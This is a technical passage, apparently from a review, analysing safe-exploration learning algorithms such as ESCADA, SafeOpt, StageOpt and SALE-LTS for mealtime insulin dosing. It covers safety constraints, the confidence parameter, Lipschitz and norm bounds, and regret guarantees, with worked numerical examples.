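Suppose a patient's expected toxicity at the full dose is 0.5, the threshold τ is also 0.5, κ is 0.2 and δ is 1 percent. The square root is about 3.03, so the term in parentheses is 0.5 + 0.61 = 1.11, and g(a) can be at most 0.45. A limit on expected toxicity alone would allow the full dose, and with symmetric noise half of such patients would exceed the threshold. If the noise were known to follow a bell curve, 2.33 could replace 3.03, and the limit on g(a) would rise to 0.52.

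The learner still has to estimate c(x). It divides each observed toxicity by g(a) to remove the effect of the dose, then fits the weights by least squares. It skips rounds with a dose of zero, which reveal nothing about c(x). The fit gives a range of plausible weights. The learner is pessimistic about toxicity and optimistic about benefit, so it uses the highest plausible value of each. It calculates the largest safe dose from that toxicity, then gives that dose if the highest plausible benefit is positive and no dose otherwise.

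The regret after T rounds is at most of order d√T, ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of patient characteristics. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The regret compares the learner with an ideal policy that knows the weights but obeys the same safety limit, so it doesn't include the benefit patients lose because the limit is strict.

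In simulations by Dragazis and Pacchiano with 5 or 10 characteristics and 10,000 rounds, their algorithm exceeded the cost threshold in 0.02 percent of rounds. An algorithm that limited only the expected cost, as in the work of Pacchiano and colleagues, exceeded it in 13 to 24 percent, depending on the threshold. The second algorithm was not guaranteed to avoid these violations, and Dragazis and Pacchiano acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair. It still shows how much the rate of violations depends on the definition of safety.

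They also measured regret on NASA data from lithium-ion batteries, with current as the dose, voltage change as the benefit and temperature as the harm. They fitted a linear model to about half the data and treated it as the truth, so their assumption of linearity was guaranteed to hold. Neither test involved a drug. For insulin, the method would need a second limit for high glucose and another way to choose its first safe dose, because it assumes that a dose of zero is safe, which is not true before a meal. Its noise model would also have to allow for variation at a dose of zero, since glucose varies even without injected insulin.

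### How bad the worst outcomes are

A limit on the probability of glucose below 70 treats 69 and 35 alike. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes severity into account by averaging the worst outcomes. In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019), Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues motivate it with knee replacement. A patient who will have the operation once or twice cares about the spread of possible results, and less about the average over hundreds of operations. For insulin, a condition might be

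CVaR₅%(G) = average of the lowest 5% of glucose values ≥ 70

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) puts a limit of this type on a learner that otherwise maximizes expected reward. Value at risk, a related measure, is a percentile. Requiring the 1st percentile of glucose to be at least 70 is the same as allowing at most a 1 percent chance that glucose falls below 70, which is why *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) calls such a limit a chance constraint.

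Suppose two doses each lower glucose below 70 after 1 percent of meals, one to 65 and the other to 35. A limit on the probability of falling below 70 treats them the same, but the average of the worst 1 percent of outcomes is 65 for the first and 35 for the second. This average depends on how many outcomes it includes. If the second dose gives 35 once in 100 meals and the next four lowest values are all 90, the worst 5 percent average 79. The dose then passes a limit of 70, although a patient who takes it at every meal reaches 35 about once a month.

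Extreme outcomes are also slow to learn about, since the worst 1 percent of 100 meals is one meal. Keramati and colleagues designed an algorithm that quickly finds policies with a good CVaR, and in a simulator of type 1 diabetes it beat simpler ways of exploring. They did not try to keep outcomes safe during learning, and they recommend the method for settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

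A simpler way to account for severity is to limit the probability of glucose falling below each of the two thresholds that diabetes clinicians already use, 70 and 54 mg/dl. With a standard deviation of 15, keeping the probability of falling below 70 to 5 percent requires an expected glucose of 95, and keeping the probability of falling below 54 to 0.1 percent requires 100. The learner would aim for at least 100 to meet both limits.

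### Safety over a whole course of treatment

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong from the first dose to the last:

P(G₁ ≥ 70 and G₂ ≥ 70 and … and G_N ≥ 70) ≥ 1 − δ

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, extend the joint constraint, which limits the chance that a patient has any harmful episode, to every moment between clinical visits. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this differs from limiting expected harm. If 5 percent of patients have ten episodes of hypoglycemia each and the rest have none, the chance of any episode is 5 percent, but the expected number per patient is 0.5. The weakness of the joint constraint is that it does not count further episodes after a patient's first.

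The chance of at least one episode is at most the sum of the chances at each meal. Wachi and colleagues use this to replace the joint constraint with a stricter one that is easier to handle. To keep the total risk within 5 percent over 90 meals, about a month, each meal can carry a risk of 0.05 ÷ 90, or about 0.06 percent.

The table compares the lower limits for a patient whose true glucose follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dl.

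| Safety condition | Lowest expected glucose allowed (mg/dl) | Chance of falling below 70 at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Expected glucose at least 70 | 70 | 50% |
| At most a 5% chance of falling below 70 at each meal | 95 | 5% |
| Average of the worst 5% at least 70 | 101 | 2% |
| At most a 1% chance of falling below 70 at each meal | 105 | 1% |
| At most a 5% chance of any value below 70 in 90 meals | 119 | 0.06% |

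The last condition rules out aiming for 112.5 mg/dl, the target in ESCADA. Stricter protection against low glucose raises average glucose, and high glucose also harms the patient, though more slowly.

For mealtime insulin, safety is best defined as a limit on the actual outcome of every dose. This limit applies to the event that hurts the patient, and good results at earlier meals or in other patients can't excuse a bad outcome. Severe hypoglycemia needs a separate, stricter limit. A cumulative limit is also useful as a second check, because small risks add up over a thousand meals a year. The American Diabetes Association's goal for time with glucose below 70 mg/dL is a cumulative limit.

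### What the confidence parameter promises

A learner judges safety from estimates, so its guarantee comes with a probability of failure. In Demirel and colleagues' analysis of ESCADA, δ is the largest allowed probability that the patient's true response curve falls outside the model's confidence intervals at any dose, in any context, in any round of the whole treatment. While the curve stays inside them, every recommended dose keeps expected glucose within the safe range.

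If δ is 5 percent and 1,000 patients each have their own learner, the expected number of patients for whom the guarantee fails is at most 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. A failure doesn't necessarily injure the patient, since the intervals may be wrong only at doses the patient never takes, or the expected glucose may be 69 instead of 70. The guarantee concerns only expected glucose, so even if it holds for all 1,000 patients, chance variation can still make many of them hypoglycemic. The figure of 50 also assumes that the model is right. A mistake common to all the learners, such as underestimating the noise, could make the guarantee fail for hundreds of patients at once.

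In Dragazis and Pacchiano's work, δ is the tolerated risk that a single outcome exceeds the limit even when the learner's estimates are good, and δ′ is the risk that the estimates are wrong. The first risk applies to every dose, so "99 percent safe" per dose can be a much weaker promise than "95 percent safe" per patient. With δ at 1 percent and a dose at each of three daily meals, 1,000 patients could together have about 11,000 episodes of hypoglycemia a year.

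Reducing δ widens the safety margin fairly slowly. The multiplier √(2 ln(1/δ)) rises from 2.45 at 5 percent to 3.72 at 0.1 percent, so a risk 50 times smaller requires a margin about one and a half times as wide. But with a standard deviation of 15, the lowest permitted expected glucose rises from 107 to 126 mg/dl, an increase the patient would notice in their long-term average.

### Who should choose the risk

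Choosing δ is a medical decision, because it determines how much hypoglycemia a patient risks in exchange for lower average glucose. Software developers can easily treat it as a technical setting and leave it at the 5 percent customary in statistics. ESCADA already takes its target and safe range from the clinician, who should also set δ. The same δ is more dangerous for a patient who lives alone, or who no longer feels the warning signs of low glucose, than for one whose partner can help.

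It would be sensible for the manufacturer and the regulator to set a maximum risk for all users, and for the clinician and patient to choose a lower one if they want. The clinician and patient would need to see the risk in terms they can judge, such as the expected number of hypoglycemic episodes a year. The manufacturer should check that the software stays within the chosen risk, because this takes data from many patients. At a risk of 0.1 percent per meal, a patient would have about one episode a year, and neither they nor their doctor could tell from experience whether the true risk was 0.1 percent or 0.3 percent, but records from thousands of patients would show the difference.

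## How can an algorithm try new doses without giving an unsafe one?

A clinician or a dose calculator can usually provide at least one safe dose for a given meal. The algorithm typically starts from that dose and explores in small steps. If 7 units keep glucose well inside the safe range, 7.2 units are probably safe too, and the glucose reading after 7.2 units may then justify trying 7.5.

To guarantee that a new dose is safe, an algorithm needs a limit on how much the response can differ between nearby doses. A Lipschitz bound, L, is an assumed limit on how fast the response changes with the dose. If L is 50 mg/dl per unit, changing the dose by 0.2 units changes expected glucose by at most 10 mg/dl.

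### Expanding a set of safe doses

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, used this idea to build an algorithm called SafeOpt. It looks for the action with the highest expected reward f(x) and avoids any action whose expected reward is below a threshold h. One of their test problems was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats. The reward was activity in the leg muscles, and they wanted to avoid weak responses because bad electrode settings set back recovery and often cause pain.

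SafeOpt starts from an initial safe set and models f with a Gaussian process. In each round it calculates a confidence interval, from l(x) to u(x), for every action. It then certifies a new action x′ if some action x that is already in the safe set satisfies

l(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

The left side is the lowest reward that x′ could have, given the algorithm's information about x. If that reward is acceptable, the algorithm adds x′ to the safe set.

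The algorithm then chooses an action from this set. It considers actions that might still be the best, along with "expanders", whose results might let it certify more actions as safe. It picks whichever of these has the widest confidence interval.

Expanders matter because a simpler rule can get stuck. Sui and colleagues tested a rule that always took the certified action with the highest upper confidence bound. Sometimes an algorithm could reach a better region only by first trying actions with low rewards, just above the threshold. The simpler rule never tried those actions, so it never found the better region.

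For SafeOpt, Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action it takes is safe and it eventually finds one within ε of the best reachable reward. "Reachable" excludes any action that lies beyond an unsafe gap too wide to cross in certified steps. The number of rounds needed is at most the smallest t for which

t ÷ (β × γ) ≥ C × (R + 1) ÷ ε²

Here R is the number of reachable safe actions, β sets the width of the confidence intervals, γ measures how much one can learn about the curve from t readings, and C is a constant that depends on the noise. A larger safe region therefore takes longer to explore, and halving ε quadruples the right side.

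Expanders tend to lie near the edge of the safe range, which is a drawback for patients. Suppose 7.9 units of insulin bring a patient's glucose to the target of 112.5 mg/dl, and each further unit lowers it by 40 mg/dl. A version of SafeOpt for insulin would also try doses near 8.9 units, where expected glucose is about 72 mg/dl. It would try them only to find where the safe range ends, with no benefit to the patient.

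### Exploring first, or only when necessary

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, an algorithm that works in two stages. It first expands the safe set until it has estimated the response at every expander to within ε, or until a fixed number of rounds has passed. It then searches that set for the best action with a standard method such as GP-UCB. Separating the stages helps when safety and benefit need different measurements. In a clinical trial, for example, staff could spend the first stage asking only whether a stimulus is comfortable.

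StageOpt chose electrode patterns for one tetraplegic patient in 564 gripping trials over 10 weeks. It never selected an unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its patterns worked better than the physicians' best choice. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. That many trials are feasible when a patient can do dozens a week, but at three meals a day, 400 trials of mealtime insulin would take more than four months.

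In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause objected that SafeOpt and StageOpt explore the whole safe region even when the task needs only part of it. Their method, GoOSE (Goal-Oriented Safe Exploration), is an add-on for an algorithm that has no safety mechanism. The algorithm proposes an action, and if GoOSE can already certify that the action is safe, the algorithm takes it. Otherwise, GoOSE tests other actions, already certified as safe, that give information about the proposed one, until it can either certify the proposal or rule it out. In simulated navigation tasks, GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer samples than an earlier safe method that explored without a goal.

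The extra tests are a problem for dosing. Suppose the underlying algorithm proposes 7.9 units, but GoOSE can certify only doses up to 7.48. GoOSE would test 7.4 units and, depending on the result, perhaps another dose before allowing 7.9. A robot can repeat a movement this way, but a patient about to eat breakfast needs one dose now and cannot take 7.4 units, wait two and a half hours, and then start the same breakfast again. Demirel and colleagues reject GoOSE for this reason.

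The algorithm could spread the tests over similar breakfasts on later days. But each test would be the patient's actual treatment for that meal, so its distance from the target would count toward the regret.

### How ESCADA chooses a dose

ESCADA gives one certified dose per meal and learns from that dose alone. It keeps a separate safe set for each context. In the experiments by Demirel and colleagues, a dose calculator supplies the first safe dose. At each meal, ESCADA follows these steps.

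1. **Update the model.** Write x for a combination of context and dose, and y for the list of past readings. The Gaussian process estimates the response at x as

   μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

   with variance

   s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

The covariance k(x, x′) is the model's assumption about how similar the responses at x and x′ are. The list k(x) holds the covariances between x and each past combination, the matrix K holds those between the past combinations, and σ² is the variance of the noise. With one past reading, this is the calculation that moved the estimate at 7 units from 120 to 96 in the earlier example.

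2. **Calculate confidence bounds.** The lower bound is l = μ − √β × s and the upper bound is u = μ + √β × s. ESCADA also uses the Lipschitz bound to trim any interval that extends too far beyond the interval of the nearest dose on a fixed grid.

3. **Expand the safe set.** ESCADA certifies a new dose d′ if some already certified dose d passes both of these checks:

   l(d) − L × |d − d′| ≥ T_min

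   u(d) + L × |d − d′| ≤ T_max

   SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE check only one limit.

4. **Choose a dose.** The selection rule is called TACO (target-based confident acquisition). It keeps the certified doses whose confidence intervals contain the target, and picks the one whose mean is closest to the target. If no interval contains the target, it picks the certified dose on the grid with the widest interval.

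5. **Record the result.** The patient takes the dose, and the later glucose reading goes into the next update.

TACO explores less aggressively than SafeOpt. As long as some certified dose might hit the target, TACO gives the most promising of these doses. A dose whose effect is poorly known stays eligible because its interval is wide. TACO tests a dose purely for information only when every certified dose's interval excludes the target.

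### One round with numbers

Suppose 7 units is the only dose certified so far for a particular breakfast and, based on earlier readings, expected glucose at that dose is between 140 and 156 mg/dl. The safe range is 70 to 180 mg/dl, and L is 50 mg/dl per unit.

- Lower limit: 140 − 50 × change ≥ 70, so the dose can change by at most 1.4 units.
- Upper limit: 156 + 50 × change ≤ 180, so the dose can change by at most 0.48 units.

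A dose must pass both checks, so ESCADA certifies only doses from 6.52 to 7.48 units as safe. If the true expected glucose at 7 units is 148 and each extra unit lowers it by 40, a dose of about 7.9 units would bring it to 112.5. That dose is outside the safe set, so the patient has to wait at least one more round for it.

Suppose the intervals of all the certified doses still lie above 112.5. At 7.4 units, for example, the interval runs from 118 to 150. TACO then picks the certified dose with the widest interval. If that is 7.4 units, the new reading might narrow that interval to between 122 and 144. The lower limit then allows a change of 1.04 units from 7.4 and the upper limit allows only 0.72, so the next round certifies doses up to 8.12. The patient can now receive 7.9 units.

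The dose with the widest interval could also have been 6.6 units, where expected glucose is 164. When no certified dose can reach the target, TACO doesn't consider whether a dose moves glucose toward the target or away from it, so a patient whose glucose is already too high may receive less insulin. That dose would still be within the safe limits, but a clinician would find it hard to defend.

### Using the fact that insulin lowers glucose

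In this example, the upper limit stops the algorithm from going beyond 7.48 units. The Lipschitz bound limits how fast glucose changes with the dose but not in which direction, so the rule has to allow for more insulin raising glucose from 156 to above 180, which any clinician would dismiss.

Suppose the response is also *monotone*, meaning here that expected glucose never rises as the dose increases. The algorithm then only has to check larger doses against the lower glucose limit and smaller doses against the upper one. Starting from 7 units, it can certify doses up to 7 + 1.4 = 8.4 units at once, including the 7.9 units the patient needs.

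| Assumptions | Certified doses if L = 50 | Certified doses if L = 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound only | 6.52 to 7.48 | 6.66 to 7.34 |
| Lipschitz bound, and more insulin never raises glucose | 6.52 to 8.40 | 6.66 to 8.00 |
| The same, but expected glucose must be at least 105 | 6.52 to 7.70 | 6.66 to 7.50 |

The algorithm still needs L, which bounds how fast glucose could fall. The last row uses the stricter lower limit from the earlier example, which allows only a 1 percent risk that an actual value is below 70. Under that limit, the algorithm must wait another round before trying 7.9 units, even with the monotone assumption.

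Monotonicity also means that if 6.5 and 8.4 units are both safe, every dose between them is safe. It can also let the algorithm use information from one meal for another. If 7 units leave glucose at 140 or higher after 60 g of carbohydrate, they should also do so after 80 g when everything else is the same.

In *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Losalka and Scarlett (2022) worked out how the assumption helps in theory. Their goal is to make a response as high as possible without exceeding a limit, assuming that the response never falls when a "safety variable", such as the dose, increases. Their main example is cancer drugs, many of which become both more effective and more toxic as the dose rises. For each type of patient, their algorithm, M-SafeUCB, finds the largest dose at which the upper confidence bound on the response equals the limit. It then tests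 whichever of these doses has the most uncertain response.

M-SafeUCB works without a Lipschitz bound or a search for expanders. It can reach every safe dose if a dose of zero is always safe and the response is continuous. Its guaranteed learning time does not grow with the number of options, while SafeOpt's grows with the size of the reachable safe set. In a simulated trial where toxicity rose with dose and age, both algorithms stayed within the limit, but SafeOpt's regret was much higher when its Lipschitz bound, L, was set too low.

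For insulin, a dose of zero before a meal is not safe, and the best dose is not the largest safe one. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, study a problem closer to leveling. Toxicity must rise with the dose, but the benefit may rise and then fall, which can happen when patients take several drugs together. Similarly, in leveling, glucose falls steadily as the dose rises, but its distance from the target first shrinks and then grows. Their algorithm can also start from a set of doses known to be safe instead of a dose of zero. However, it has only one safety limit, and it must be given the fastest rate at which the benefit can rise and the slowest rate at which toxicity can rise.

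ESCADA's expansion rule does not assume monotonicity. It should for insulin, because the assumption is well founded and shortens the time patients spend on doses that are too small. *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) also builds physiological knowledge into its model.

The monotonicity assumption can fail in the data even when it holds in the body. Suppose a patient takes 9 units, becomes hypoglycemic after an hour and drinks some juice, and the scheduled reading is 160. If the juice isn't recorded, the algorithm will estimate that 9 units leave glucose at about 160 and that every smaller dose leaves it at least that high. It would then recommend more than 9 units, when the patient needs less. The software therefore has to record when a patient has treated hypoglycemia, and either leave the later reading out of the model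 or correct for the treatment.

Missing context causes a similar error. If a patient takes more insulin when ill and the software has no record of the illness, large doses will appear to go with high glucose. These data contradict the assumption that larger doses lower glucose, and a model that enforces it will fit them badly.

### What ESCADA guarantees

Demirel and colleagues prove three theorems about the algorithm.

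**Theorem 1** concerns safety. If the initial safe doses really are safe for every context, then

P(T_min ≤ f(z_n, d_n) ≤ T_max in every round n) ≥ 1 − δ

The proof starts from the initial doses, which are safe by assumption. As long as the confidence intervals contain the true response, each dose that passes both checks has an expected glucose inside the range, even if the response changes as fast as L allows. The algorithm can then use that dose to certify others. A single unsafe dose in the initial set invalidates the proof, because the algorithm never removes a dose it has certified.

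The intervals depend on an assumed bound on the response curve's norm, a measure of how irregular the curve is. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers cannot currently derive this bound from what they normally know about a system. Fiedler (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, proposes LoSBO, which guarantees safety using a Lipschitz bound instead of a norm bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data and points out that a Lipschitz bound is similarly hard to estimate.

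**Theorem 2** concerns the regret of TACO when it can choose any dose, with no safety limits. For a fixed sequence of contexts, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_N ≤ √(C × N × β_N × γ_N)

where N is the number of meals and C = 8 ÷ ln(1 + 1/σ²). Suppose all the confidence intervals are correct. The interval of the best dose then always contains the target, so TACO always has at least one candidate. The dose it picks also has an interval that contains the target, and the true response lies in the same interval. The response therefore cannot be further from the target than the width of the interval. If the interval at 7.9 units runs from 100 to 124, for example, the regret for that meal is at most 24 mg/dl. Adding up these widths over all meals gives the bound.

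Losalka and Scarlett note that, with a common choice of covariance for smooth curves, γ grows only like a power of log N. Total regret then grows roughly like √N, so the average distance from the target shrinks toward zero.

**Theorem 3** adds the safety limits, but only for a single context that repeats in every round. It requires a *safe path* from some initial safe dose to the best dose. This means that every dose d between the two satisfies

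T_min + ε < f(z, d) < T_max − ε

where ε allows for imperfect knowledge of the response. For insulin, monotonicity makes this condition easy to meet. If 7 units bring glucose to 148 and 7.9 units bring it to 112.5, every dose in between gives a value between those two. A response that swung out of the safe range and back again would block the path.

Under this condition, and with a fine enough grid of doses, the regret satisfies

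R_N ≤ √(C × N × β_N × γ_N) + T̄ × N_z

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here γ_N covers only the doses the algorithm can choose for that context. T̄ is the highest value that the measurement can take, and N_z is a constant that does not depend on N. The added term is the price of safety. It covers the rounds in which the algorithm is still expanding its safe set toward the best dose.

This term is larger than it needs to be. If T̄ is 400 mg/dl and N_z is 20 meals, the term is 8,000 mg/dl. But while Theorem 1 holds, every dose keeps expected glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dl, which is at most 67.5 mg/dl from the target, so 20 meals can add at most 1,350 mg/dl.

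The restriction to one context is more serious, because patients rarely eat exactly the same meal from the same starting glucose. If every new kind of meal needed its own period of expansion, the total time spent on expansion could grow in proportion to the number of meals. Demirel and colleagues say that a bound for mixed meals would need further assumptions about how contexts arrive. In their simulations, readings from one meal improved the doses for others, but no theorem covers this.

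### The linear version

For the linear version of leveling, Demirel and colleagues designed SALE-LTS (Safe Leveling via Linear Thompson Sampling). Thompson sampling explores by drawing a random but plausible model of the world and acting as if it were correct.

SALE-LTS first estimates the weights by regularized least squares, an ordinary line-fitting method that also keeps the weights from becoming too large. It then works out which other weights are plausible given the data. A dose enters the safe set if the predicted response stays within the limits for every plausible set of weights, which is equivalent to

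C₁ ≤ xᵀθ̂ − margin(x) and xᵀθ̂ + margin(x) ≤ C₂

where θ̂ is the estimate. The margin is larger for combinations of context and dose that differ from those the learner has already seen. Finally, the algorithm adds a random change to the estimated weights and picks the safe dose whose response under the changed weights is closest to the target.

For the earlier patient, with estimated weights (4, 1, −40), a 60 g meal and a starting glucose of 150 mg/dl, the predicted response is 390 − 40 × dose. Using this estimate directly, the algorithm would give 6.94 units to reach the target of 112.5 mg/dl. Suppose the random draw changes the weights to (4.1, 1, −39). The prediction is then 396 − 39 × dose, and reaching the target takes 7.27 units. Under the original estimate, this dose leads to 99 mg/dl. If the margin is 27, the plausible responses run from 72 to 126, so the dose is safe and the algorithm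 gives it. At 7.5 units, the original estimate predicts 90, and with a margin of 28 the lowest plausible response is 62, so the algorithm would not give that dose.

SALE-LTS does not have to expand in small steps from one dose to the next. Each reading improves the same few weights, so it can certify a distant dose as soon as the margin there is small enough. With d numbers in x and T rounds, its regret is at most of order

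√T × (log T)^(3/2) × d^(3/2) × (log d)^(1/2)

This bound has the same order as the one for linear Thompson sampling without safety limits. Unlike ESCADA's Theorem 3, it allows the context to change in every round, because the same weights apply to all meals. However, it assumes a straight-line response.

### Should the same patient always get the same advice?

Demirel and colleagues call an algorithm consistent if it always gives the same dose for the same meal and patient history. ESCADA is consistent because its rules contain no randomness. SALE-LTS is not, and neither is a second version of ESCADA that uses Thompson sampling. That version draws a random response curve from the Gaussian process and picks the certified dose whose response on that curve is closest to the target.

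The difference can be large early in treatment. Suppose each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dl and the model's uncertainty near the target has a standard deviation of 30 mg/dl. If the randomly drawn curves shift up and down by that amount, the recommended dose varies with a standard deviation of 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 units. Provided the safe set was wide enough, a patient who closed the app and asked again would see a dose that differed by about 0.85 units on average, which would change glucose by about 34 mg/dl. When the uncertainty has shrunk to 8 mg/dl, the average difference is about 0.2 units.

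The randomized version of ESCADA can recommend different doses from the same inputs. Each dose would be certified safe, so the randomness does not weaken the safety guarantee. But a clinician who saw two different recommendations would reasonably suspect a fault, and a patient could keep asking until they got a dose they liked. Randomness also makes it harder to explain later why a patient received a particular dose. The deterministic version is the better choice for routine care because it performed similarly in simulation and is the only one of the two with a regret bound.

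A developer using Thompson sampling could draw the random numbers once per meal and store them. Repeated requests would then give the same dose, and an investigator could reconstruct the decision. Two patients with identical histories could still receive different doses, which would be hard to explain outside a trial. Randomness can be useful in a trial because researchers who know the probability of each dose can estimate how a different dosing rule would have performed.

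Consistent advice can still change from day to day. If ESCADA recommends 7 units for today's breakfast, the reading afterward may change its recommendation for the same breakfast tomorrow to 7.4. A clinician can follow that change if the software displays the new reading and the new estimate. A dose that TACO picks because its interval is the widest is harder to explain. Before the patient takes that dose, the software should show the clinician that it was chosen because its estimate is the least certain.

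## What do the guarantees assume, and what happens when the assumptions fail?

ESCADA's safety theorem applies to any patient who meets its assumptions, but it cannot show that a real patient meets them. The table lists the assumptions and what happens when each is false.

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| Someone can name at least one safe dose for every context | The first dose can harm the patient, and the algorithm may use it to certify other unsafe doses |
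| The response is no more irregular than a known bound | The algorithm takes steps that are too large |
| Readings scatter in a bell curve of known width | The confidence intervals are too narrow |
| The same dose in the same context always has the same expected effect | Doses certified months ago may no longer be safe |
| A safe path leads from a first dose to the best one | The patient may stay on a dose that is safe but not the best |

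### Why an algorithm cannot start from nothing

Before the first reading, the model in the earlier Gaussian process example gives every dose an interval from 40 to 200 mg/dl. That is wider than the safe range, so the model cannot certify any dose as safe, and the first dose has to be chosen some other way.

Even if one dose is known to be safe, justifying a different dose requires an assumption about how the patient responds. Suppose 7 units before breakfast always bring two patients to 110 mg/dl, but an extra 0.1 units would bring one to 106 and the other to 40. Their records are identical, so an algorithm that gives 7.1 units to the first patient would also give it to the second. It can justify the increase only by assuming that no patient responds as abruptly as the second. Without that assumption, it must stay at 7 units. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says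 that nobody can certify a reinforcement learning policy as safe without assumptions about the structure of the unknown system, and its own method also requires a safe start.

The linear version of leveling assumes much more, that the response is a weighted sum, but its bound is easier to interpret. Demirel and colleagues require a known limit on the length of the weight vector. For the patient with weights (4, 1, −40), that length is √(16 + 1 + 1,600), or about 40.2, and nearly all of it comes from the correction factor. A clinician can judge whether one unit of insulin could lower this patient's glucose by more than, for example, 80 mg/dl.

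### Where the first safe dose comes from

For a toxic drug, the first dose can be zero. In *Safety by Design*, the learner can even give the first patient a small positive dose. If M is the highest expected toxicity that any patient could have at the full dose, a dose is safe when

g(a) ≤ τ ÷ (κ√(2 ln(1/δ)) + M)

With the earlier values (τ = 0.5, κ = 0.2, δ = 1 percent) and M = 1.5, the limit is 0.5 ÷ (0.61 + 1.5), or 0.24. The first patient can therefore receive about a quarter of the full effect before the learner has any data.

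Mealtime insulin has no such dose. By the calculator's arithmetic, our patient's glucose would reach 180 mg/dl without insulin even after the smallest meal in the ESCADA experiments, 20 g from a starting glucose of 100. It would reach 470 after 80 g from a starting glucose of 150.

A cautious dose can also be unsafe. The next table shows the safe doses for a 60 g breakfast with a starting glucose of 150 and a correction factor of 40.

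| True carbohydrate ratio (g per unit) | Doses that keep expected glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dl |
|---|---|
| 7.5 | 7.25 to 10 units |
| 10 | 5.25 to 8 units |
| 15 | 3.25 to 6 units |

No dose is safe for both a patient with a ratio of 7.5 and one with a ratio of 15. If the clinician knows only that the ratio lies between those values, the algorithm has no initial safe set and cannot begin.

The best evidence that a first dose is safe is the patient's own record of taking it before a similar meal, with a glucose reading afterward. But the theorem requires a safe dose for every context, and no patient has records for every combination of meal and starting glucose. A guideline can offer a starting dose for typical patients, such as 10 units a day of basal insulin, but it does not adjust for individual meals. A dose calculator covers every context, which makes it a practical choice for ESCADA,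 but one wrong carbohydrate ratio affects the dose at every meal.

A clinician who doubts the settings can start below the calculator's dose. If the ratio of 10 is right, cutting the dose by 20 percent, from 7 units to 5.6, leaves glucose at 166. If the true ratio is 15, glucose ends at 86 with the smaller dose instead of 30. If it is 7.5, glucose ends at 246 instead of 190, but high glucose is normally less urgent than low glucose.

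### The smoothness bound

The algorithm requires a numerical bound on the norm of the response curve. This number determines how wide the confidence intervals are and how far each step can go. Demirel and colleagues describe a bounded norm as a mild assumption, which is true of assuming that some bound exists, but knowing its value is a stronger assumption.

Suppose expected glucose at 7.5 units is between 120 and 130 mg/dl, and each extra unit lowers it by 50. If the Lipschitz bound L is set to 50, ESCADA certifies changes of up to 1 unit as safe, and expected glucose at 8.5 units is still about 75. If a developer sets L to 25, ESCADA certifies changes of up to 2 units, and expected glucose at 9.5 units would be about 25 mg/dl. TACO would usually choose a dose that brings glucose closer to the target, but the guarantee would no longer rule out 9.5 units.

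Fiedler and colleagues measured how often a wrong bound leads to unsafe choices. They generated a response curve with a norm of 10 and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times for each setting. No run broke the safety limit when SafeOpt used the true norm, but 1,338 did when the norm was set at 2.5. When they ignored the norm and used intervals of two standard deviations, a common shortcut, 2,862 runs broke the limit. They add that every SafeOpt implementation they know of relies on a shortcut of this kind, which invalidates its theoretical guarantee.

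Programmers use shortcuts because the theoretical intervals are often too wide to be useful. ESCADA's theorem multiplies the standard deviation by √β, where

β = 2L² + 300 × γ × (ln(n/δ))³

At the 15th dose, with δ at 5 percent and γ at only 1, √β is at least 236. Even a standard deviation of 1 mg/dl would give an interval at least 472 mg/dl wide, while the safe range is 110 mg/dl wide. ESCADA's safe set grew within 15 doses in simulation, so Demirel and colleagues probably used much narrower intervals there, which the theorem does not cover.

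Setting a very high bound does not solve the problem, because the algorithm may then stop exploring. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* describes a test of SafeOpt on a curve with a norm of 5. SafeOpt made unsafe choices with a bound of 1, while with a bound of 25 it stayed safe but did not find the best point in the rounds available. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice if they rely on such a bound for safety.

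### Attempts to replace or estimate the bound

LoSBO, the alternative from Fiedler and colleagues, needs only a Lipschitz bound and a maximum error E for any reading. Its safety proof does not depend on the Gaussian process at all. Adapted to two limits, it would certify a new dose d′ after a reading y at dose d if

y − E − L × |d − d′| ≥ 70 and y + E + L × |d − d′| ≤ 180

If E is 45 mg/dl, three times a standard deviation of 15, the rule allows a dose change only after a reading between 115 and 135. Repeating the dose doesn't help much, because the rule uses single readings instead of their average. Normally distributed errors also have no maximum, so an occasional error would exceed E and break the assumption.

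A clinician can at least discuss a Lipschitz bound for insulin. Demirel and colleagues suggest setting it well above the patient's correction factor. But the calculator that supplies the first dose also uses the correction factor, so an error in it could make both the first dose and the later steps unsafe.

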